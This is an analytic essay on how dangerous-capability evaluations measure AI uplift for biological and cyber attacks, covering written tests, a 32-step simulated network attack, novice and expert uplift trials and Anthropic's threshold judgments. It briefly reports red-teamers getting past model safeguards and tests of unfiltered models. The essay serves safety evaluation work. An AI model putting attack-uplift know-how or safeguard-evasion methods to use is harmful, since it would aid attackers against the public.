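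In AISI's biology tests, models' abilities rose over the same period but reached expert level at different times. Models first outperformed PhD biologists on open-ended questions in early 2024 and beat experts at written troubleshooting in mid-2024. They began writing feasible protocols in late 2024. They did not beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs until mid-2025, and models up to October 2025 still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

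AISI based the photograph questions on problems that a novice would meet when following a protocol. Models reached expert level on them more than a year after surpassing biologists with doctorates on tests of knowledge. An evaluator who took a model's poor results on these questions in early 2025 as proof that it could not help an expert would have been wrong about help with knowledge. Tests written for novices can be harder for a model than tests written for experts, so evaluators cannot assume that the tiers are nested just because novices know less.

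The help an attacker can get from a model also depends on its safeguards. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions and how well their safeguards resisted attack. In one pair of tests on biological misuse, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Two models with equal scores could therefore give a novice very different amounts of help, and a well-guarded model could help an expert but not a novice.

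### Why one ladder works better for cyberattacks

AISI grades its cybersecurity tasks by how much skill and experience a person would need to complete them, using a single scale with four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, while expert tasks typically require more than ten years. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks. By late 2025 they completed half of them, and AISI had seen a model complete an expert task for the first time.

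Success rates still fall from one tier to the next, as they should if the tiers are nested. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 73% of the expert tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts its success rate at about 95% on the non-expert tasks and about 85% on the apprentice tasks. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each harder task but only 2.5 million for each easier one, so the drop would probably be steeper with equal budgets.

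However, these are averages, and many individual tasks may not fit the pattern. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail one of the apprentice tasks but pass an expert one. In cybersecurity, nesting holds only approximately, across groups of tasks.

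The ladder suits cybersecurity better than biology mainly because an AI model can carry out the steps of a cyberattack itself. Reconnaissance, intrusion and movement through a network all happen in software. If a model can complete an expert's task without help, a novice can use it to get a result they could never have achieved alone, so the difference between a novice and an expert matters less. In biology, someone still has to do the bench work, so the result also depends on how well that person can apply the model's expertise.

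Cybersecurity evaluators can also test a whole chain of steps at once. AISI built a simulated corporate network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, those results would imply success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. A gain of two percentage points per step would be hard to notice in a test of isolated skills, yet it would double the rate of complete attacks. Anterola and colleagues concluded that no single biological evaluation tests a whole chain of steps in this way.

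Even so, Anterola and colleagues propose tracking the ability to find weaknesses separately from the ability to develop attacks on known ones, alongside the test of the full chain. They base this on an external analysis that placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks on known weaknesses, while its advantage in finding weaknesses was less clear.

The simulated networks also resemble some attackers' targets more than others. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A criminal with little skill can look for a weakly defended company, but a state that wants to disrupt a particular power grid has to get past that grid's defenses. For such an attacker, avoiding detection may be the bottleneck, and a model could reach the top of the ladder without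 being tested on that ability.

A task's level on the ladder also indicates who could do the task unaided, but not who would gain most from a model that can do it. A model that completes expert tasks gives a beginner a new ability and lets an expert work faster and run more attacks at once. One score can describe the model well, but the evaluator still has to work out how the model affects each group.

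### Biological design tools and language models

The clearest counterexample to nesting comes from biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI systems that researchers train on biological data, such as protein sequences, and use to design new proteins or other biological agents. He argues that language models mainly give more people access to what is already possible, whereas design tools mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled actor could cause. Combining the two could enable more people to cause that greater harm.

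A beginner would gain little from a design tool alone. The tool may output a protein sequence, but the user still has to specify a sensible goal, choose among candidates, make the result and test it. Sandbrink expected that designing a pathogen with optimized properties would require significant skill, time and resources even with AI tools. For an expert team that can already do most of this, the tool may remove the step that limits the team. A design tool is an extreme version of Model Y in the invented example.

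Low scores on the novice's tests would not rule out danger from such a tool. A program that produces only protein sequences cannot answer a question about virology or find the mistake in a written protocol, so it would score zero on both kinds of test however much it helped with design. No sensible evaluator would call it harmless for that reason, but that mistake is easier to make with a language model that a developer has trained further on biological data, because that model can take the tests and do badly. Sandbrink suggested that such models could eventually become the most powerful design tools.

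Design tools may also affect parts of the risk formula that tests of individual steps do not cover. The United States left biological weapons it had developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could endanger its own troops. Sandbrink argued that more predictable and targetable agents could make biological weapons more attractive to states. That would increase both the number of attempts, N, and the chance that each one succeeds. A score for help with design would measure at most the second effect.

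In 2023, design tools could create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions, and Sandbrink called the risks he described largely speculative. The tools have since become more numerous and more capable. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. They also describe models that generate whole genes and longer stretches of genome. The count shows how widely the technology has spread, but it is a weak measure of danger because many such tools serve purposes like vaccine development.

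Anterola and colleagues also expect language models to help mostly with planning and the informational side of modifying an agent, and design tools to help more directly with the modification itself. This supports the view that a single test of language-model knowledge would miss something experts could use. However, the argument is based on what the tools do, not on trials in which beginners and experts used the same design tool.

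The contrast could also fade as tools improve. Sandbrink noted that a tool whose designs worked the first time, without laboratory testing, would lower barriers as well as raise the ceiling. Users would need less skill to choose among designs, but someone would still have to make the product.

### When language models operate the design tools

Language models can now run design tools for a user, which could make the counterexample less important. Sandbrink anticipated this in 2023, suggesting that language models could let people use design tools through ordinary language, that AI laboratory assistants could help turn designs into physical agents, and that language models might eventually become better at design than the specialized tools.

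Anterola and colleagues cite two peaceful examples. CRISPR-GPT automates the planning of gene-editing experiments and is meant to help researchers who are not experts in the technique. In the Virtual Lab, AI agents used several protein-design programs to design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratory experiments validated the designs. Neither project shows that a beginner could carry out a dangerous design.

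*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about harmful design, though it involved no human users. The average risk score of mutations proposed by 15 language models rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when the models could use design tools, on a scale where zero is the average for mutations that laboratories had measured. The models with tools also had more rounds to revise their answers, and a comparison without tools was too noisy to separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra rounds.

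These results make nesting more plausible for general-purpose language models. Operating a design tool requires understanding the goal, choosing suitable software and interpreting the output. A model that can do this will usually have enough biological knowledge to pass many of the novice's knowledge tests. Even without tools, the models that Wang and colleagues tested did better than the average measured mutation, so general training seems to bring some design ability. A general language model with Model Y's profile, strong at design but lacking basic knowledge, therefore looks unlikely unless a developer deliberately trains one.

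Capabilities can rise together but at different speeds. Liu and colleagues found that models did very well on laboratory-automation and DNA-assembly tasks that drew on published methods, but were weaker on a task that required new reasoning. One scale with a higher cut-off for experts could allow for this gap if it stayed roughly constant from model to model. If a developer closed the gap with specialized training, the higher cut-off would be too lenient.

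If one agent in the invented example had Model X's knowledge and Model Y's ability to use design tools, the novice copying an existing weapon would have a chance of 0.045 and the expert team 0.030. The agent's two test scores would average 0.55, higher than for either model alone, and a single suite would correctly flag it for both tiers.

If the novice used the agent to attempt a new weapon instead, the chances would be 0.9 for knowledge, 0.05 for bench work and 0.2 for design. Even with the expert team's 0.2 for scale-up, which is generous, the novice's overall chance would be 0.0018, or about one in 560, compared with about one in 33 for the expert team. The agent would let a novice produce a design, but the novice would still struggle to make it. Laboratory robots might eventually change this, since Sandbrink expected them to reduce the need for manual skill.

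Part of the counterexample would remain for expert teams whatever language models could do, because experts can run design tools themselves. An openly available design tool would be just as useful to them even if a language model did poorly on a test. A better tool could also raise a team's chance of success without changing the language model or its score on a knowledge test. A rule-out for experts therefore has to specify which tools the model could use during testing, and evaluators would need to repeat the tests when better tools appeared, even if the developer had not released a new model.

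## What trials with novices have found

Human uplift trials measure more directly than written tests how much a model helps the person using it. Written tests are good proxies for help to novices only if people using high-scoring models do much better than people without them. That is roughly what happens when novices answer test questions, but the pattern is weaker when they write a complete plan and weaker still when they do laboratory work.

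### Answering test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They defined novices as people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, switching between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding task each, with or without models. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

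Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 0.277 out of 1, compared with 0.051 for novices without them and 0.222 for experts. Novices with models also did best on an earlier release of the human pathogen test on which Beam later scored 61%, scoring 0.413, compared with 0.104 for novices without them and 0.310 for experts. They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. These results may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts, because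 the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models' scores when working alone were a fair guide to these results. On the pathogen test, novices with models did as well as the average model alone, which scored 0.411. They fell short of the models on a molecular biology test, scoring 0.253 against 0.492, and on LAB-Bench, scoring 0.422 against 0.605. Misplaced doubt about the models' answers seems to explain part of the gap. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, and half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

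This evidence supports written tests less strongly than it appears to. The trial gave novices the same kind of questions that evaluators give to models, and Zhang and colleagues found that the novices' responses often contained text written by a model. A novice who copies a model's correct answer gets the same score as the model without necessarily understanding the answer. The trial therefore shows that novices can obtain a model's answers and submit most of them, but not that they could use the answers for anything else.

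Models gave no measurable help on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design exercise on which participants with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main research paper on the subject, so the exercise tested how well people could interpret a source they already had. Participants also received incomplete instructions by mistake, and the models refused some requests, so the result is weak evidence that models help less once a novice has the right document.

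Refusals were not a major obstacle elsewhere. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The safeguards may still have withheld information, since a novice may not notice when an answer leaves out something important.

### Writing a complete plan

Someone planning an attack has to put the steps in order, leave none out and make each one fit the next, which requires more than answering separate questions correctly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied this with 527 non-specialists. The team came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that also designed the scoring for the Beam trial. Each participant planned a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

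One group spent a day planning with only a search engine. A second spent a day planning with an unreleased language model. A third spent one day planning with the search engine and the next revising the plan with the model. Gupta and colleagues could therefore estimate two effects, which they call generative uplift (help with writing a plan from scratch) and revisionist uplift (help with improving an existing one). At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had been used. Some graded the science, and others graded practical matters such as the chance of being caught.

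Gupta and colleagues set a strict rule in advance for when uplift would count as material. On at least one measure, the generative and revisionist gains both had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and cover at least a tenth of the scale. Separately, the experts judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the field.

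| Domain | Least schooling allowed | Most schooling allowed | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | Unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field | 69% | No |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject | Unfinished major or minor in biology or a related field | 19% | No |
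| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | Unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science | 26% | No |

Experts' ratings of the model's instruction did not predict which participants would gain. The ratings were almost equally high in the chemical and radiological domains, but only the radiological plans passed the test for material uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not indicate where they add risk.

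The model may have helped participants even where the last column is "No". A gain smaller than a tenth of the scale does not meet the rule, however certain it is. In the chemical domain, revising plans with the model improved their practical side but not their science. The revision results could overstate the model's contribution, because participants had four more hours to work on their plans and no group revised without the model. After the developers added safeguards against the radiological risk, repeat tests found no result above the thresholds.

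Gupta and colleagues also explain why they set a minimum and a maximum level of schooling. They excluded people with no technical education because such people could not act on a model's guidance and would meet further obstacles at every later stage. The nuclear domain had no minimum because its scenario involved smuggling rather than weapon design, and introductory physics courses teach little about either. They excluded people with training above the maximum because these people could already plan an attack unaided, while most safety frameworks focus on people whom a model newly enables.

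They add that including trained people would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful, because a control group with the same training would show what such people can do without a model, and the comparison would subtract it. Studying only beginners is still reasonable if the question is about beginners, although other researchers argue that better-trained people are more important to measure. Because of this restriction, the results outside the nuclear domain apply only to people who have taken at least one relevant course but have not finished a relevant degree.

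Most participants in the Beam trial were probably below that band. Reflection AI chose people from non-scientific backgrounds with an undergraduate education or less, and all but three of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Apart from that user, the results fit Gupta and colleagues' view that people without technical schooling can rarely use a model's guidance.

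An evaluator could not have confidently predicted this difference from the two models' scores on written tests. Beam scored highest of 13 open models on the human pathogen test, but it led Kimi K3 by only one percentage point there and by 1.5 points on virology troubleshooting. Kimi K3 led by about ten points on tests of molecular biology and advanced biological reasoning. An evaluator who already knew the result could pick whichever tests matched it. Beam also refused high-risk requests much more often than Kimi K3, which alone could explain the difference between the two groups.

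Reflection AI concluded that Beam had a slight safety advantage in this setting and that neither model offered material uplift to novices. It acknowledged that the trial was small, the result was not statistically significant and nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory. The conclusion about uplift is too strong for the evidence. Both groups had a median score of zero, but the risk formula uses the average chance of success across all attackers, and a few capable users can account for nearly all of that average. One person without a science background got a substantial score using only a model, and groups of ten are too small to show how rare such people are.

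Earlier planning trials were also small. Gupta and colleagues list a study by the research organization RAND, which compared 15 teams using models from 2023 or earlier and found no significant difference. They also list Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, which had eight to ten people per group. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. This is some evidence that a more capable model gives a novice planner more help, but the groups were too small to show it reliably.

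### Working in a laboratory

Only a few trials have had novices do laboratory work. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five participants used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

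On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the model group and two from the other. With so few people, the model group's true success rate after two attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower than the other group's to about 60 points higher. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what novices could do alone.

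The pilot is more useful for showing what went wrong. In preliminary sessions using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, volunteers repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were often long enough to slow people down. A written exam would reveal neither fault, because exam questions don't depend on the equipment in a particular room and a long answer can still get full marks.

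Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for the research group Active Site and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, each with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities or other fields.

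The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the materials were unrelated to any dangerous virus.

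Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They knew each task's goal but had to work out a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that scored high on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of DNA-assembly problems. They used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. If good results on written tests carried over to lab work, the group with models should have done much better than the internet group. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to finish the three core tasks (cell culture,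 DNA assembly and virus production).

In fact, four people (5.2%) in the group with models finished them, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with anything from models lowering the success rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by about seven. This range excludes the 15-point gain that the panel had forecast, but the forecast rates of 27% and 12% have a ratio of 2.25, which is within the confidence interval. The panel clearly underestimated how hard the work was for both groups, but the trial provides much weaker evidence that it was wrong about the ratio of their success rates.

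The rate in the internet group is higher than Righetti's guess that 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in a technical subject could synthesize a virus. But the tasks were easier than actually synthesizing one, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA assembly and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

### Where the models helped

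The models seem to have helped most with getting started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. A statistical analysis estimated the probability that access to models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The group with models also submitted their first requests for materials sooner.

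For DNA assembly, however, their requests were no more likely to be correct. Participants had to analyze sequences and choose matching pieces of DNA. The models often gave them the wrong sequences or materials, and the participants could not recognize the errors.

Participants did much better at cell culture, which about 69% of people with models completed, compared with 55% of those without. The difference was 13.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from about minus 2 to plus 29. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for their number.

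This result casts some doubt on the idea that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and on recognizing healthy cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and models helped most clearly with this task. Models helped less with DNA assembly, which depends more on explicit information. Novices may therefore be able to learn some of what researchers call tacit knowledge from videos, written instructions and repeated practice, at least up to the standard this trial required.

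Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the first group's disappointment was probably with the models rather than with the work in general.

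Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of any benefit. This suggests a modest benefit, but the evidence is weaker than the planned comparison because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

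### How well written scores predict novices' results

Together, these trials suggest that written tests are a good measure of how much a model helps novices get knowledge they lack, but a poor measure of how much it helps them do laboratory work. Models that scored highly usually gave novices the answers they needed. Similar models made a smaller and less certain difference when novices had to complete a long piece of work.

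The link between a model's score on the human pathogen test and its novice users' performance can weaken when the task changes from answering questions to writing a plan. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices using models that averaged 0.411 on this test scored 0.413 on it. Beam scored higher on a newer version of the test, yet all but one of its users scored zero for their plans. Refusals may explain some of this, but both tasks involved only writing, so part of the gap seems to arise before any laboratory work, when novices have to turn correct answers into a complete procedure.

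Several features of written tests could produce this gap. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Test questions also usually call for a single answer, with no later steps that depend on it. In the lab, one wrong choice of material can waste days of otherwise correct work, so a model that answers most exam questions correctly can still leave a novice with a failed experiment.

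The product formula for attacks also predicts that more novices will make progress but few will finish if models raise their chance of success much more at the early steps than at the later ones. Hong and colleagues' results look like this, although the small numbers at the final steps make the pattern less certain. A novice who gets further may also be more likely to succeed eventually, so failure within eight weeks doesn't prove that the help was useless.

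No trial has tested whether higher-scoring models help novices do better laboratory work, which would require comparing several models with clearly different scores. Hong and colleagues offered everyone in the model group the same selection of strong models, and the pilot used only one model. These trials can show that high scores did not bring large gains, but not how much the gains would change if scores rose or fell. Scores on written tests could still rank models correctly even if evaluators overestimate how much any of them helps.

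### Older models

The most common objection to the bench results is that the models are out of date. Hong and colleagues' participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only partway through. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models of that generation averaged 0.411 on the human pathogen test. The 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 0.483 and 0.61 on the test's 2026 edition, though the two editions may differ in difficulty.

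Newer models might remove some of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues found. Wrong DNA sequences are an obvious example, because people design sequences on a computer and software can check much of that work. Three open models in Reflection AI's comparison passed every attempt at a benchmark task that involves dividing a DNA sequence into pieces that fit back together. Hong and colleagues also point to newer systems with specialized biological training that make fewer sequence errors. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst that current models could do.

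Better models would probably help less with steps that fail because of poor technique, but this is hard to judge. A model that reliably understood photographs or video could correct a novice's technique as they worked. In AISI's tests, models began to outperform experts at troubleshooting from photographs around the time of the trial. But 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so the trial provides little evidence of how much this ability could help someone who used it regularly.

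No team appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026, though Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such results appear, the age of the models tested in the 2026 papers is a good reason not to treat those papers as reassurance about current systems. But the models' age does not make written tests a good measure of practical help in the laboratory. Models from 2025 had already beaten experts on several of these tests, so an evaluator could not have used expert-level scores to tell when that help became large.

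### Little practice with the models

Inexperience with AI may also have limited the gains. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial received four hours of training in using language models, and the rules prohibited studying the tasks outside the sessions. Use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models alone often beat novices who had access to them, which also suggests that people left much of the available help unused. Some participants in that trial had experience writing prompts or evaluating models, so its gains might be larger than most beginners would see.

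Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze. Heavier users should have done better if practice were the main problem. A standard increase in use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with a large benefit or none. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from heavy use.

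The researchers also checked whether previous experience with biology or language models affected how much the models helped with cell culture, and detected no difference. This is only weak evidence against Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people with some university biology gain more than complete novices, because the trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience and the analysis covered one task.

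A real attacker might spend months learning to use a model well, which could raise their chance of success even if the model and its score on written tests stayed the same. This is a reason to treat the trial as a measurement of ordinary beginners rather than the most determined ones. It is also a reason not to rely on a written score alone, because the same score would correspond to different amounts of help as users became more skilled.

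### Too few successes

Low statistical power is the hardest objection to answer. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because far fewer people finished than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its main result therefore shows that very few novices completed the core tasks, but doesn't rule out that models affected how many did.

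Even the combined estimate is too uncertain to show whether the gain is large enough to cause concern. Anterola and colleagues gave a doubling of success as an example of a trigger for concern, and Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 per task includes both no gain and more than a doubling. Small gains can also build up. If models made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the three core tasks is much lower, at 1.32, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35.

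*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the Los Alamos pilot, argues that people and circumstances vary too much for a formal test of whether uplift occurred, and that researchers should instead record in detail where novices fail and how they use the model. Such records can explain a result, as the wrong DNA sequences do in the larger trial, but they can't show whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold, because that requires an estimate of how much the success rate changed.

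A larger trial could give a clearer result, but it would be expensive. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group and the same statistical test, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than three times the size of the earlier trial, which occupied a laboratory for eight weeks, and developers would probably release newer models before the larger trial finished.

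## What tests of expert-level help have found

A test of whether AI helps experts has to cover the steps where experts get stuck. Those steps are harder to imitate safely, and few people are qualified to attempt them or judge the results. Most of the evidence comes from small trials and specialists' opinions, though the number of automated tests is growing.

### Early tests with experts and students

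*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports one of the few trials to include both novices and experts. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used the internet alone, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Everyone wrote answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which specialists marked out of ten.

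With GPT-4, the experts' answers were 0.88 points more accurate on average, and the students' were 0.25 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. The trial could easily have missed a moderate one. With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if that gain was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Experts gained more than students, contrary to what many people would expect, but because neither gain was significant, the comparison is weak evidence about which group benefits more.

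Later in 2024 OpenAI evaluated o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable non-experts to make one, because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Righetti objected that the published results did not establish the claim about non-experts. The model had done at least as well as experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had reported no human score for comparison on a test of tacit knowledge. The model did worse than experts on a test of DNA cloning, but it lacked the software tools the experts had used.

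He mainly argued that results with trained experts don't establish what a novice could do. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave OpenAI's conclusion some support, since very few novices finished the core tasks with or without models, but OpenAI did not have that evidence in 2024.

### How Anthropic tests for help with new weapons

Anthropic runs separate tests for CB-2, its novel-threat threshold, and describes them in the system cards it publishes with new models. The threshold now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Its earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

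Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and the other on creative biology. It also lists two rounds of expert red teaming, one of them with a US government center for AI standards. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic again ran a virology trial, along with a second trial built around a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic recruits biologists with doctorates for such trials. These biologists can recognize many of a model's errors, so the results measure what a model adds to existing skill.

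Anthropic also runs tests that the model takes alone, including several for Mythos Preview that are relevant to the known-threat threshold and one that is relevant to CB-2. The CB-2 test compared the model with top human performers at sequence modeling, which means predicting a molecule's behavior from its biological sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, added a second test, the "black-box" RNA task. The model has to predict the properties of RNA sequences and then use its predictions to design new ones.

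To keep refusals from hiding a model's abilities, Anthropic tests several versions from different points in its training, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score any version achieved. Some versions of Opus 4.6 were better at biology and others at cybersecurity, so the combined scores represent a somewhat stronger model than any Anthropic released. This bias is sensible when the aim is to rule out dangerous abilities, because missing one is the more serious error.

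### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

Anthropic has so far concluded that none of its models reaches CB-2, but its confidence has fallen over time. In February it wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder, partly because Opus 4.6 approached or passed high scores on tests meant to give early warning. In June it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

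Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly across the whole set of chemical and biological tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic concluded that these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

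The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them from the model's system card. Anthropic ran two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said it would have been impossible to finish within 16 hours without the model.

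The quality of the reports improved much less than the speed. No report has scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. For example, it cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

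Nearly doubling the time saved therefore did not produce a plan that graders thought likely to work. In the product formula, the model seems to raise the chance of success at the early steps, where experts already do well, and to leave the limiting step mostly unchanged. The time savings are also estimates. Graders who say a report would have taken 15 days, and participants who call the task impossible, are imagining a group without the model. Hong and colleagues' participants changed their minds over eight weeks about how much models helped them, so there is reason not to rely heavily on such impressions.

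Some of the low marks may have been due to operational problems rather than the model's judgment. Participants reported significant problems of this kind, and Anthropic traced some to particular products and tools. An attacker with better software might have avoided those. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which fits the view that a user's own expertise still matters, but one report is weak evidence.

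A model's poor judgment also matters less to a team of experienced scientists than to a beginner, because the team could discard its weak ideas and still benefit from its fast literature review. The weaknesses that keep Mythos 5.2 from replacing an expert may therefore do little to stop it from helping one. This may be why Anthropic could judge that Mythos 5 would significantly help well-resourced attackers but still not cross the threshold.

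thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. He doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that suddenly overcame these failures. The feasibility score offers one possible trigger. A jump from three to seven, say, would be easy to notice, but if Anthropic tests only finished or nearly finished models, it would see the jump only after training one.

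### When Anthropic relies on a ranking instead

Anthropic does not repeat the human trials for every model. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, with automated tests only, according to summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). It estimated that Haiku was less capable than Opus 5 at developing new biological weapons, and much less capable than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Since none of those models meets CB-2, it concluded that Haiku doesn't either.

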